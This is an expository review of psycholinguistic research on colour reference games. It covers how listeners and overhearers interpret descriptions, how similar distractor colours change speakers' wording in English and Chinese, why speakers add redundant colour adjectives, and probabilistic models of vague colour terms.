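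Slips probably explain few of the errors in close rounds. In far rounds the colours are easy to see and name, and listeners still make mistakes about 3% of the time. If slips are equally common in every condition, they account for at most about 3 of the 17 percentage points of error in close rounds.

Testing descriptions on new listeners is the most useful of these tests, because it needs nothing from the original pair. Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2019) used this test to judge colour descriptions in *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. They asked some people to write helpful descriptions and others to write deliberately ambiguous ones, such as "Color of the rainbow", and three people played the listener for each. They also included misleading descriptions, which fitted a distractor. Listeners' success in finding the target correlated at 0.70 with these three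 grades of quality. The best of the standard automatic scores, which count the words a description shares with reference descriptions, correlated at only 0.48.

They acknowledge that their method treats every error as the speaker's fault, although no listener is perfect. Using several listeners reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because all of them may struggle with the same pair of colours in a close round.

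### Testing whether the context mattered

To test whether a listener uses the context to interpret the words, an experimenter can keep the message and change the distractors. But if the message is "blue" and a new distractor is a better blue than the target, any listener will switch to it, even one who never compares the patches with each other.

A better version keeps two of the patches and changes only the third. For example, the message might be "the medium one" and two of the patches a mid-blue and a dark blue. The medium one is the mid-blue if the third patch is pale blue, but the dark blue if the third patch is black. A listener who scores each patch separately can't make this switch, because changing the third patch may change the probability of each blue but not the odds between them.

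Newman and colleagues used a control that works the other way round. They took 180 pairs of rounds with the same three colours but different targets, so a good description for one round was usually misleading for the other. This shows whether a listener is using the words, because someone who always clicks on the most vivid patch will choose the same patch in both rounds. It doesn't show whether the other patches affect how the listener understands the words, so the two controls complement each other.

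A third method is to compare people with a program that interprets the message without seeing the context, such as Monroe and colleagues' basic listener. It turns the words into a region of colour space, and only then checks how close each patch is to that region. For "drab green not the bluer one", the patches were a greyish green (the target), a greyish blue-green and a yellowish green. The program mapped the message to low-saturation greens away from blue, a sensible reading of the words alone, and gave the yellowish green a probability of more than 99%. The speaker had presumably used "drab" to exclude the yellowish green, which was brighter, but the word only excludes it by comparison with the other patches.

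The program still found the target in 83% of rounds, compared with 90% for people. This gap doesn't measure how often context mattered, because the program fails in some rounds for other reasons, such as rare words, and succeeds in some by luck. Its individual errors are more informative than the overall gap, particularly errors in rounds that human listeners get right.

### Participants and overhearers

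A new listener who reads a recorded message is an overhearer. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) uses the psychologist Herbert Clark's definition of overhearers as spectators with no rights or responsibilities in the conversation. This definition covers programs as well as people who read the transcript years later.

Overhearers do worse than participants even when they hear every word. In a classic 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark, summarised by Wang and colleagues, pairs matched cards over several rounds while other people listened. The listeners in the pairs were nearly perfect. Overhearers got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who started listening only in the third round did worst, at 68–73%, although they could stop and restart the recording.

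The main reason is that the speaker keeps explaining until the listener understands, and doesn't know or care whether the overhearer does. If the listener says "got it" after four words, the speaker stops, and an overhearer who needed a fifth can't ask for it. Overhearers who join late have also missed the rounds in which the pair agreed on what their short names meant.

Boyce and colleagues tried to separate these disadvantages. They chose ten games in which the pairs or groups had developed especially idiosyncratic names for twelve abstract shapes, and had 196 new people read the transcripts. Some read a game in its original order, and others read it shuffled. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 2.2, and having played in the original game multiplied them by a further 4.4. Someone who would choose correctly 60% of the time with a shuffled transcript would do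 so about 77% of the time reading in order and 94% as an original player. Boyce and colleagues warn that the original players may also have tried harder or spent more time, so part of their advantage over people reading in order may not come from taking part.

Even so, outsiders understand a lot. In another of their experiments, people who read single rounds from many different games chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) tested both people and programs as outsiders, varying the amount, order and relevance of the earlier talk they saw. Without relevant history, the programs beat chance but did substantially worse than people.

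The human score of 90% in the colour game is an awkward standard for programs, because it comes from listeners who could ask questions and had played earlier rounds with the same speaker. Junker and colleagues note that the models they tested could only read what had already been said. A fairer comparison would use people who read the same transcripts. The models' disadvantage is probably smaller for colours than for abstract shapes, because the colours change every round and most rounds contain a single message, so a pair has less chance to develop private names. The disadvantage should be largest in rounds where the listener asked a question, which could be checked by scoring those rounds separately.

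## How distractor colours change what speakers say

Researchers compare speakers' descriptions to see how the other colours shaped them, since a listener's click shows only whether a description worked. In *Effect of referent similarity and communication mode on verbal encoding*, Krauss and Weinheimer (1967) asked people to name one colour chip out of four. Speakers gave longer names when the chips were similar than when they were dissimilar. The experiment also compared monologue with dialogue, in which the listener's replies can affect the length of a description too.

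Smith and Larson (1970), in *The verbal loop hypothesis and the effects of similarity on recognition*, compared describing a colour with recognising one. In the recognition task, people saw a colour and then tried to pick it out of a set of four. In the communication task, one person described a colour in a set of four and another used the description to find it. Similarity to the other three colours affected both tasks in the same way, for adults and for six-year-olds. Smith and Larson took this as support for the idea that people rely on a verbal description even when they are only recognising something. A simpler explanation is that similar colours are hard to tell apart, with or without words. Under either explanation, similar colours are harder even for someone working alone, so some of a speaker's extra words in a difficult round may not be for the listener's benefit.

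### One brown square, different neighbours

Baumgaertner and colleagues kept the target the same and changed the squares around it. Nineteen native English speakers saw 12 scenes of four squares and gave each target a colour term that would let someone else find it. They were not allowed to refer to the other squares, which ruled out comparatives such as "the bluer square". Speakers could therefore adjust to the distractors only through their choice of colour term.

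When the brown square had a close competitor, the share of people who called it "brown" fell from 72% to 40%. "Dark brown", which at most two people had used without a competitor, rose to 43%. So the ban on comparatives didn't really prevent comparison, because people used "dark" here much as they would have used "darker".

The rose square had no such obvious fallback. When there were competitors, the share of people who called it "pink" fell from 30% to 21%, and people used 21 different terms instead of 10, including "dusty rose", "dull light fuchsia" and "terra cotta". Part of that increase may come from counting more answers, because the tally with competitors seems to combine several scenes. But the tally for brown seems to do the same, and the number of different terms there fell from six to five. Speakers have to improvise when they don't have a good default name to which they can add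 one modifier.

Psychologists call the ease of naming a colour its codability, and they measure it by how short its descriptions are and how much speakers agree on them. Brown is clearly more codable than rose when measured by agreement. Speakers agreed less on both colours when a competitor appeared, so codability measured in a game depends partly on the distractors.

Seventeen other people then played the listener for 29 pairings of a scene with a term. They had real trouble only with rare terms for hard-to-name targets that had competitors. For brown and magenta targets with a competitor, they were right 98% of the time, whether the term was common or rare. A program that tied each term to a single colour would have solved only 4 of the 29 cases (about 14%, although the paper gives 7.25%), which is worse than clicking at random. People evidently accept many different words for a colour,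 as long as one square fits the word they hear better than the others do.

The speakers' percentages are rough, because in a single scene one speaker is worth about five percentage points.

### Speakers add words more than they add rare ones

In the much larger Stanford recordings, speakers could say whatever they liked, comparatives included. Monroe and colleagues measured these features of their messages:

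| Feature | Far | Split | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Characters per message | 7.8 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| Messages with a comparative | 1.7% | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Messages with a superlative | 2.2% | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| Messages with a negation | 2.8% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Messages with a highly specific colour term | 7.0% | 7.6% | 7.4% |

Speakers use one extra word on average when one distractor is near the target colour, and a little over half a word on top of that when a second is also near. Dividing characters by words gives about 4.6 characters per word in far rounds and 4.5 in close ones, so speakers were mostly adding short words rather than replacing short colour names like "blue" with longer ones like "periwinkle".

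These are averages per message, not per round, so a speaker who typed "medium pink" and then "the medium dark one" counts as having sent two short messages. If speakers sent more follow-ups in close rounds, which seems likely, the table understates how much more they said in those rounds.

The use of specific terms rose only slightly, from 7.0% to 7.6%, or about six more messages in every thousand. The increase is statistically detectable because the sample is so large. Monroe and colleagues had expected specific terms to become worth the risk once the basic ones were too ambiguous. The risk they describe is that a speaker may know a precise word but doubt that the listener does. Nearly everyone knows "dark" and "brown", and together they convey most of what a rarer word would.

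Comparatives, superlatives and negations all become several times more common in close rounds, but at least 57% of messages in those rounds contained none of the three. Presumably many of these messages relied on ordinary adjectives like "bright" or "dull".

### Why one neighbour favours "darker" and two favour "darkest"

Comparatives peak in split rounds, while superlatives nearly triple from split to close rounds. To see why, suppose the target is a blue with a lightness of 40, and the distractors are a blue of 50 and a red of 45. "The darker blue" works well because "blue" rules out the red and "darker" rules out the other blue.

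If a third blue, also at 45, replaces the red, "the darker blue" becomes ambiguous, because the blues at 40 and 45 are both darker than the one at 50. "The darkest blue" fits only the target. A superlative requires all the candidates to be comparable on one dimension, which is much more likely when all three colours are close together.

If the target is the blue at 45, neither form works, and the speaker needs something like "the medium one" or a negation. But colours can also differ in vividness and hue. With three colours in random order, the target is in the middle on any one dimension a third of the time. If the three dimensions varied independently, it would be in the middle on all of them in only one round in 27. Some superlative is therefore usually true of the target, although the difference may be too slight to see or hard to put into words.

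The preference for one form over the other is far from absolute. Comparatives dip only slightly in close rounds, from 14.2% to 12.8%. Three similar colours can still fall on both sides of a naming border. If two are blue and one is purple, for example, "the darker blue" still works. Superlatives also appear in some split rounds, because a target can be the brightest of three quite different colours.

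Negation is useful when there are one or two near distractors, because the speaker can describe them instead of the target. "Not the red or blue one" identifies the third patch without naming its colour. "Blue but not bright blue" names a category and then excludes part of it.

How often people say "darker" also depends on how much the colours differ in lightness, but the documentation of this is inconsistent. The 2017 paper describes drawing colours uniformly from RGB, which would produce dark and light ones. In their 2018 paper on the Chinese game, Monroe and colleagues write that the English collection used a single lightness and therefore contains no black or white. Colours with the same nominal lightness can still look lighter or darker than one another, as pure green and pure blue do. Anyone who wants to explain how often a particular word is used should first check how the recorded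 colours differed.

### Coding the descriptions

Monroe and colleagues had far too many messages to read closely, so they coded them by program. To find comparatives and superlatives, they used software that labels each word's part of speech, then looked for the labels for comparative and superlative adjectives and adverbs. This catches "more purple" as well as "bluer". To find negation, they searched for the string "not".

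The program measured specificity using WordNet, a database of English that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. It turned adjectives into nouns ("reddish" into "red"), kept the nouns that WordNet lists under "color", and recorded the depth of the deepest one in each message. "Purple" and "pink" are at depth 7, "teal" and "rose" at 8, and "magenta" and "taupe" at 9. The program classed any message with a colour word deeper than 7 as highly specific.

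These rules are quick and consistent, but they record forms, and the same form can do different jobs:

| Message | What the rules pick up | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| "The darker blue one" | A comparative | Nothing important |
| "drab green not the bluer one" | A comparative and a negation | Both apply to a distractor, not to the target |
| "Medium pink" | None of the three constructions | An implied comparison with lighter and darker pinks |
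| "deep magenta, purple with some pink" | A specific term, "magenta" | "Deep", which narrows the colour further |

The most serious gap, shown in the last row, is that WordNet depth ignores modifiers, so "brown" and "dark brown" get the same score. This measure would have missed the clearest change in Baumgaertner and colleagues' experiment. The nearly flat row for specific terms in the Stanford data therefore means that speakers rarely switched to rarer colour words, but their descriptions may still have been more precise. Depth is also a poor guide to rarity, since "tan" is as deep as "taupe" but far more familiar.

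Searching for "not" misses "isn't" and "without", and it also finds "another" unless the search is limited to whole words. It also counts "not sure" as a negation, though the speaker is expressing doubt rather than describing the colour.

Errors like these matter mainly when they are more common in one condition than another, because they can then create or hide an effect. Hesitation is probably more common in close rounds, for example, so "not sure" would inflate the count there. A reasonable check is to draw a few hundred messages from each condition, have two people code them without knowing which condition they came from, and compare their coding with the program's. The coders should also mark whether each comparative or negation applies to the target or to a distractor, because no automatic rule used so far makes that distinction.

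### The same game in Chinese

If speakers lengthen their descriptions because the task requires it, the same should happen in other languages. Monroe and colleagues tested this with 5,774 messages in Mandarin Chinese, from a game with the same rules and three conditions. Chinese messages also got longer as the colours became more similar, and negations became more common. Superlatives followed a similar trend in the two languages. Chinese messages were shorter overall, but this may reveal little about the language, because Chinese is written without spaces and the word count depends on how a program divides the text.

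In English, comparatives were most common in split rounds, whereas in Chinese they were about equally common in split and close rounds. Monroe and colleagues suggest that grammar may explain the difference, because Chinese modifiers come before the noun and some linguists hold that long ones sound unnatural or "Europeanized". The difference may also be due to chance. The English gap was only 1.4 percentage points, and a gap of that size could easily fail to show up with fewer than 2,000 Chinese messages per condition.

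Chinese and English speakers also differ in how they make colour terms more precise. By the WordNet measure, Chinese speakers used far fewer specific terms. But the measure understated their precision, because the program first had to translate the Chinese words into English and could not recognise the common Chinese strategy of naming an object of the right colour, such as grass (草) or the ocean (海). When the researchers checked 200 messages in each language by hand, they found such descriptions in 27 of the Chinese messages (13.5%) and 7 of the English ones (3.5%), a difference too large to put down to chance.

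Monroe and colleagues note that Chinese has many narrow colour terms, so having fewer basic terms than English can't fully explain why its speakers borrow from objects, though this is a common explanation. The narrow terms are rare, however, and speakers may have avoided them in favour of nouns that everyone knows, such as "grass". If so, they were solving the same problem as English speakers who avoid "taupe" and add "dull" instead.

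Two languages are limited evidence about human language in general, and these two samples are not fully independent. The Chinese speakers were workers based in the United States, and a few of their messages contained English words. English and Chinese also divide up colours in fairly similar ways. A stronger test would use a language with a much smaller colour vocabulary, such as Waorani or Pirahã, both spoken in the Amazon region. Far rounds would be especially interesting there, because colours with different names in English might share a name, and speakers would then need modifiers even when the colours look nothing alike.

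### Are the extra words for the listener?

Speakers may use more words in close rounds to help the listener, because they see that "blue" could be misunderstood. Alternatively, close rounds may contain colours that are harder to name, and people may use more words for such colours whoever is listening. The two explanations are easy to confuse because colours that look similar are often also harder to name, according to *Color in Reference Production* (2017), a study of how people describe objects.

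The difficulty of naming some colours can't explain all of these effects. The brown square was equally easy to name in every scene, yet fewer people called it "brown" when it had a competitor. The pattern of comparatives and superlatives is also hard to explain this way. Speakers might give a longer description of a colour that is hard to name, but that difficulty gives them no reason to call it "the darkest" more often when it has two near neighbours than when it has one.

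Difficult colours may still account for part of the increase in length. The statistical tests on the Stanford data allow for some pairs being wordier than others, but not for some colours taking more words to describe. To estimate how much the colours contribute, an analyst could compare the description of each close-round target with descriptions of far-round targets of almost the same colour. Any remaining difference in length would be due to the distractors, and the rest of the original difference would be due to the colours themselves. Most targets should have a match among the more than 15,000 far rounds.

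Even a clear effect of the distractors would not prove that speakers had the listener in mind. Someone looking at two browns may think "dark brown" because the contrast is what they notice. Speakers' preference for familiar words could likewise come from wanting the listener to understand or, as Baumgaertner and colleagues point out, from the difficulty of retrieving rarer terms. The 1968 experiment in which people wrote for themselves or for someone else is better evidence that people consider their reader, since only the audience changed. However, its participants named colours one at a time, with no distractors.

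The most direct test would combine the two designs. The speaker would see a dark blue target, a lighter blue and a red, and would learn that the lighter blue is hidden from the listener. A speaker who considers the listener should just say "blue", while one who only describes the visible contrast should still say "the darker blue".

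## Why speakers name a colour when they do not need to

In a game with bare colour patches, the speaker has to talk about colour because there is nothing else to describe. When the candidates are objects that also differ in kind, shape or size, the speaker can leave colour out, but often doesn't. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, gives the example of someone who asks for "the blue cup" when there is only one cup, which makes "blue" redundant.

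Speakers add an unnecessary colour far more often than an unnecessary size. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which speakers added a colour 79% of the time when size alone would have identified the object, but added a size only 7% of the time when colour alone would have been enough. On a strict reading of Grice's maxim of quantity, these extra words are mistakes. They also make descriptions harder to interpret, because a speaker who says "blue" may not have checked whether the listener needs to know the colour.

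### Colour contrast or variety in general

Koolen, Goudbeek and Krahmer (2013), in *The effect of scene variation on the redundant use of color*, had people describe one piece of furniture among several, where colour was never needed to identify it. Degen and colleagues report that in one experiment, where the kind of furniture was enough to identify the target, speakers named its colour in 4% of low-variation scenes and 24% of high-variation ones. In another, where speakers also had to give the size, the rates were 9% and 18%. Koolen and colleagues proposed that speakers in a varied scene are less sure which properties rule out the other objects, so they default to a conspicuous one.

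However, all the furniture in a low-variation scene had the same colour, so the experiments can't separate the effect of variety in general from the effect of differences in colour. Long, Moore and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Contrast perception as a visual heuristic in the formulation of referential expressions*. They had 31 students ask for one of nine different shapes, so a noun such as "the star" was always enough. In half of the displays, the shapes shared one colour but varied in size and border. In the other half, every shape had its own colour, but all had the same size and border.

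The students named colours mainly when the colours differed. If variety in general prompted colour words, the displays with one colour should have produced more of them, because their shapes varied in more ways. When only size and border differed, the students often added those. Speakers seem to mention whatever visibly varies, and they notice differences in colour most easily.

Rubio-Fernández had already found a large effect of colour contrast with clothes. Speakers looked at a paper doll and asked the experimenter to click on the matching garment out of four, which were all of different kinds. These are the shares of requests with a redundant colour:

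| Garments on display | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Four colours | 95% | 59% |
| One colour | 37% | 5% |

Contrast on the screen can't explain the 37%, because everything there was the same colour. Rubio-Fernández suggests that English speakers mention the colour of clothes anyway because it matters so much to them as clothes. In a parallel experiment with geometrical figures, English speakers named a redundant colour 46% of the time when the colours differed and never when they were the same. The doll may also have contributed, because it wore three garments of different colours, so speakers saw a colour contrast even when the screen showed none.

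Colour words can also carry over from earlier rounds. Long and colleagues reanalysed data from 60 young adults, half of whom saw one-colour displays interspersed with extra displays that contained several colours. Of those 30 people, 11 named a redundant colour in at least one one-colour display, and always after they had done so in one of the extra displays. Koolen and colleagues mixed their two kinds of scene in the same way, so their figures for one-colour scenes may be too high.

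### Similar colours that are hard to name

Most such experiments used colours that were easy to tell apart and had common names. In *Color in Reference Production*, Viethen, van Vessem and colleagues studied what speakers do when the distractors' colours resemble the target's. People describing bare patches say more about colour when the colours are similar. Speakers describing objects can mention other properties instead, and in these experiments they mentioned colour less often when the colours were similar.

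There are two possible reasons. Similar colours are harder to tell apart, so naming the colour helps less to identify the target. They are also harder to name, because "blue" may cover both the target and a distractor, and the speaker then needs a more specific term like "greenish blue".

To separate the two reasons, an experimenter has to vary codability as well as similarity. Red and orange are neighbours, for example, but each has a basic term, whereas two blues that differ by the same amount may share one. If similarity itself discourages speakers from naming the colour, they should avoid doing so in both cases, but if they have trouble finding a name, they should avoid it mainly with the blues.

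Viethen and colleagues found that naming difficulty accounted for most of the drop in how often speakers mentioned colour. When the colour had a basic term, speakers mentioned it less often only if the distractors' colours were very similar to it, though still distinguishable. Similarity therefore has an effect of its own, but apparently only when the colours are very close.

They also varied the size difference between target and distractors. Speakers did not use colour any less when the size difference was more obvious, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that speakers compare the available properties and pick the clearest.

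"Hard to name" is still an imprecise explanation, because a colour without a basic term usually also needs a longer description. Comparing languages that divide the same colours differently would help, because the names would change while the similarity between the colours stayed the same.

### Habit, salience and the listener's search

One explanation for redundant colour words is that colour catches the eye, and naming it is easier than checking whether it is needed. Pechmann observed in 1989 that speakers often started an overlong description before they had finished looking over the display.

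Long and colleagues tested whether colours are easier to name when they differ. They asked people to name the colour of a marked shape as fast as possible, and people started speaking about 164 milliseconds later when the display had many colours. So speakers add colour words most often where those words take longer to produce, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation. Colour contrast might still make speakers more likely to think of mentioning colour, but the task did not test this because people were told to name it.

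Rubio-Fernández argues that redundant colour words often help the listener find the object. If the cup is the only blue thing on the table, an English listener who hears "the blue…" can look at it before hearing "cup". In Spanish the colour comes last, so a listener who hears "la taza azul" may have found the cup before hearing "azul". This would explain why Spanish speakers use fewer redundant colour words, though speakers of the two languages may also differ in their general habits.

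In a second experiment, Rubio-Fernández had 29 Spanish speakers ask for objects in grids of 12, some of them in impossible colours, such as a pink banana. About half of the speakers read a warning that earlier participants had caused confusion by overlooking a second object of the same kind. For the oddly coloured objects, the rate of redundant colour words was 14% without the warning and 67% with it. For objects in their typical colours, the rate was zero in both groups. A listener who hears "banana" is likely to start looking for something yellow, so the warned speakers added the colour mostly where leaving it out could mislead.

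Long and colleagues found that odd colours made speakers add colour words only in displays of many colours. This suggests that speakers don't add the words just because odd colours are more striking, since a yellow pig is as odd among yellow objects as among objects of many colours.

The best recent evidence that speakers consider the listener comes from Taliaferro and Schulz (2026), in *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?*. They asked 240 English-speaking adults to record instructions for a partner, shown in a photograph as either a three-year-old or an adult. Speakers added more redundant colour words for the child. Only the supposed partner changed, so the shapes can't explain the difference. Young children are slower at visual search, so they have more to gain from the extra word. In a further experiment, where colour would not have helped the search, speakers used no more colour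 words for children than for adults.

If speakers name colours to speed up the search, they should do so more often when there are more objects to search through, as earlier laboratory studies found. However, Taliaferro and Schulz found no difference between displays of two, four and eight shapes. They suggest that the variety of screens participants used at home, or the lack of a live partner, may have hidden the effect.

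Long and colleagues propose that speakers compromise between their own convenience and helping the listener. Speakers learn from experience that a property that varies across a scene usually helps people find things in it. They can then mention such a property whenever they notice the contrast, without working out what this particular listener needs. Redundant colour words would therefore take little effort to produce and still be useful on average.

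Helping a listener search doesn't always require more words. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), artificial speakers learned from estimates of where a listener would look. Their descriptions became less redundant but more ambiguous, and the average length fell from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0. Their original descriptions were far longer than "the blue cup", so there was much more to cut.

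### Words that fit only to a degree

Degen and colleagues argue that the extra colour word may not be redundant. Their version of the Rational Speech Acts model replaces true-or-false meanings with degrees of fit between 0 and 1.

Suppose the target is a blue cup, and the distractors are a red jug and a red plate. Suppose also that a noun fits objects of its own kind to degree 0.9 and other objects to degree 0.1, and that a colour word fits objects of its colour to degree 0.99 and others to degree 0.01. The fit of a phrase is the product of the fits of its words. A literal listener chooses each object with probability equal to its share of the total fit.

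For "the cup", the fits are 0.9 for the cup and 0.1 each for the jug and the plate. The listener picks the cup with probability 0.9 / 1.1, or 0.82. For "the blue cup", the cup's fit is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, while the jug and the plate get 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 each. The probability rises to 0.891 / 0.893, which is almost 1.

The gain depends on the colours of the other objects:

| Distractors | "The cup" | "The blue cup" |
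|---|---|---|
| Red jug, red plate | 0.82 | 0.998 |
| Blue jug, red plate | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Blue jug, blue plate | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Adding "blue" therefore helps most when no other object is blue and not at all when they all are, which matches the effect of colour contrast. If each word were simply true or false of an object, "the cup" would succeed every time and adding "blue" could not help.

The same arithmetic explains why people add colours more readily than sizes. One of Degen and colleagues' examples has a small blue pin as the target, with a big blue pin and a big red pin as distractors. They give size words a fit of 0.8, because what counts as small is less definite than what counts as blue. "Small" then succeeds with probability 0.67 and "small blue" with 0.80. If the target is the big red pin, "red" already reaches 0.98, and adding "big" gains less than a percentage point. (Degen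 and colleagues' own table shows 0.48 and 0.50 for the small pin. Those figures result from exponentiating each fit before taking shares, a step their equation leaves out, but the colour word helps either way.)

To test the model, Degen and colleagues had pairs of players chat online about objects that varied in size and colour, and analysed 2,076 descriptions. Speakers added colours much more often than sizes, and they added more colours when a larger share of the distractors differed from the target in colour. Degen and colleagues call this share "scene variation", but it measures colour contrast, so the result agrees with Long and colleagues' findings. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the rates of each kind of description across conditions. The model had five adjustable numbers, and the values that best matched the data gave colour words a fit of 0.88 and size words a fit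 of 0.79.

The 0.82 is best read as a sign of how readily the listener settles on the cup, not as a prediction that people asked for the only cup will pick up something else 18% of the time. Kursat and Degen, in *Perceptual Difficulty Differences Predict Asymmetry in Redundant Modification*, examine whether a word's fit reflects how hard it is to see that the property applies. If it does, explaining redundant colour words by graded fit is largely the same as explaining them by how they help the listener search.

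The rule for combining words affects what the model predicts for oddly coloured objects. In another example, Degen and colleagues let "banana" fit a yellow banana to degree 0.9, a brown one to 0.35 and a blue one to 0.1. The model then predicts that speakers will say just "banana" 95%, 29% and 4% of the time, respectively. For this example, they assigned a fit to the whole phrase "blue banana" instead of multiplying the fits of the two words. With values like these, naming the colour would help even if everything on display were blue, which doesn't match what Long and colleagues found with yellow pigs. Multiplying, as in the cup example, does match their finding, because the colour word then makes no difference when everything on display is the same colour.

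Multiplying the fit of each word also gives the same result in either word order, so it can't explain why Spanish speakers add fewer unneeded colour words than English speakers. *Modeling cross-linguistic production of referring expressions* (Waldon and Degen, 2021) therefore combines graded fit with a speaker who chooses one word at a time.

### An advantage that visibility does not explain

If people name colours because colours are easy to see, the preference should disappear when another property is just as easy to perceive. Giles, Rubio-Fernandez and Mollica (2026) tested this in *Search Efficiency Drives Reference Production Across Modalities, But Colour Is Special* with baseball bats that fell one at a time and made the sound of wood or metal as they landed. Participants described one of three bats to an imaginary co-worker by its colour, its material or both.

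Before the game, each participant sorted a series of colours and sounds that changed gradually from one category to the other. The experimenters could then pick examples that were clear or doubtful to that person. In some rounds, the property that identified the bat was doubtful and the redundant one was clear. In other rounds, both properties were clear, or only the identifying one was.

*Perceptual Discriminability Drives Overinformative Reference, But Colour Information is Special*, an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, gives the statistical results for 72 people. They imply that a typical participant mentioned a redundant material about 25% of the time when the material was clear and the colour was doubtful, but only about 11% of the time when both were clear. For redundant colours, the corresponding figures were about 58% and 34%. So people add a clear property more often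 when the one they need is doubtful, rather than simply listing everything they perceive clearly.

But speakers still added colours much more often than materials, although the experimenters had matched the two for clarity. Participants saw the colours and heard the materials, so the difference may have come from sight rather than colour. In a second experiment, with 97 people, Giles and colleagues made colour less distinctive and controlled for how hard the words were to produce and retrieve, but speakers still favoured colour. One explanation in the conference paper is that speakers rely on colour generally because it has been useful to them in so many situations, which would give habit a larger role again.

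### What a colour word shows about the speaker

A colour word in a description doesn't prove that the speaker compared the candidates, because people name colours for many reasons. A speaker might say "the blue cup" because they compared it with a red cup, because they had a general impression that the colours vary, or because they had said "the green jug" a moment earlier.

Eye tracking doesn't settle the matter either. Long and colleagues describe an experiment by Davies and Kreysa in which speakers often gave enough information without looking directly at the competing object, evidently because they had noticed it in their peripheral vision. Speakers who hadn't looked at a competitor still added a modifier in 62% of the rounds that had one, compared with 3% of the rounds that didn't.

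An experimenter should therefore look at how the rate of colour words changes with the distractors, rather than at whether a colour word appears. The same target can appear among objects of its own colour, among objects of other colours, and with a second object of its kind that only colour distinguishes from it. The first condition shows how often speakers name the colour when it cannot help. Its rounds should run in a separate block, ideally with different speakers, so that speakers don't carry over colour words from the other conditions.

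Several other things have to stay the same across the comparison. Speakers use more colour words for clothes than for geometrical figures. Koolen, Krahmer and Swerts found in *How distractor objects trigger referential overspecification* that clutter also affects colour use. In Loy and Smith's *Influence of partner behaviour on overspecification*, people played with a partner who either always added redundant colours or never did, and the partner's style affected how often they added colours themselves.

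The same caution applies to modifiers in games with bare patches. A speaker who types "dark blue" in a close round might have typed it in a far round too, so only the increase in modifier use from far to close rounds is evidence that the distractors affected the wording.

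## Modelling what a colour word can mean

The example of the cup and the red jug needed only two degrees of fit for "blue", but a model of a colour game has to specify how well each of several hundred descriptions fits any colour a screen can show. The simplest models, which give each word one typical colour or a region with a sharp edge, can't account for how varied people's use of colour words is.

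### Why one point or one region per word fails

In *A Bayesian Model of Grounded Color Semantics*, McMahan and Stone (2015) analysed an online survey in which volunteers named single colour patches. Even for someone who knows the colour, predicting a volunteer's description of it is about as hard as predicting the roll of a 14-sided die.

Some of this variation comes from people drawing borders in different places. McMahan and Stone give the example of a photograph of two dogs, one darker than the other. One person captioned it as a brown dog and a tan one, and another as a tan dog and a white one. "Tan" refers to the lighter dog in the first caption and the darker dog in the second, and both captions are easy to understand. If the region for "tan" has a fixed edge and contains only one of the dogs, one caption is false. If it contains both, it can't explain how "tan" tells them apart.

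Philosophers call words like "tan" vague because they have borderline cases, which competent speakers can classify either way. Vagueness leads to a puzzle called the sorites paradox, which Stone (2016) presented with colours in a talk. If one colour is definitely blue, then surely a colour that looks almost the same is blue too. Repeating this step often enough leads to the conclusion that a plain green is blue. A sharp border would stop the argument at some step, but nobody can say which. Stone answers that a word has a border in any given conversation, but people are uncertain where it is. When two people agree that a borderline patch is blue, they rule out the borders that would exclude it.

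The border can also shift with the colours someone has just seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed each of 21 students 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call some purple dots blue. In later experiments this happened even when people knew that blue dots would become rarer, or could earn money by staying consistent.

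In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) told people after each dot whether their answer was right, and found the opposite shift, with people calling fewer dots blue once blue dots were rare. The feedback enforced a border that the experimenters had fixed in advance, whereas feedback in a colour game only concerns which patch was the target. So it is hard to say which way the border would move in a game where blues became rare, but an experimenter should not assume that it would stay the same.

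### A lexicon with uncertain borders

McMahan and Stone built their lexicon from a 2010 survey by Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd. The survey collected 3.4 million free descriptions of colour patches. McMahan and Stone kept only answers from people who reported that they spoke English and were not colour-blind, and dropped descriptions that occurred fewer than 100 times. That left 829 descriptions and 2,176,417 naming trials.

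The survey respondents saw one colour at a time, with no distractors to exclude and no listener to help. The survey is therefore a reasonable place to look for the meanings that colour words have before a game begins, but it can't show how speakers adapt those meanings to a context.

The lexicon describes each colour by its hue, saturation and value (HSV). A description has a lower and an upper threshold on each dimension, and it is true of a colour that lies between the thresholds on all three. For "yellowish green", some hues are always between the thresholds. On either side of these hues is a borderline zone where the threshold could lie, and the lexicon gives each possible position a probability.

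The probability that a colour lies between the two thresholds in one dimension is written φ. It is 1 in the definite range and falls towards 0 through the borderline zone. The applicability of the description is the probability that the colour lies between the thresholds in every dimension:

applicability = φ(hue) × φ(saturation) × φ(value)

If the three values are 0.8, 1 and 0.9, for example, the applicability is 0.72.

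Applicability alone can't predict what people say. "Yellowish green" and "chartreuse" apply to much the same colours, but people say "yellowish green" far more often. The lexicon therefore gives each description a separate weight, called availability, for how often people use it when it is true. If a description is true of 5% of the patches in the survey and makes up 1% of the answers, its availability is 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2. The model's speaker chooses each description with a probability proportional to its applicability times its availability.

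Keeping the two apart matters for the listener. Suppose the listener hears description k and wants the probability that the speaker was looking at colour x. Writing α for the availability of k, φ(x) for its applicability to x, and P(x) for how common x is:

P(x given k) = α φ(x) P(x) / Σ α φ(x′) P(x′)

The sum runs over all the colours x′ that the speaker might have seen. Because α is the same in every term, it cancels, so the listener learns nothing about the colour from the rarity of a word like "chartreuse". In this model the listener learns only that the word is true, because the speaker picks at random among true descriptions, regardless of how informative they are.

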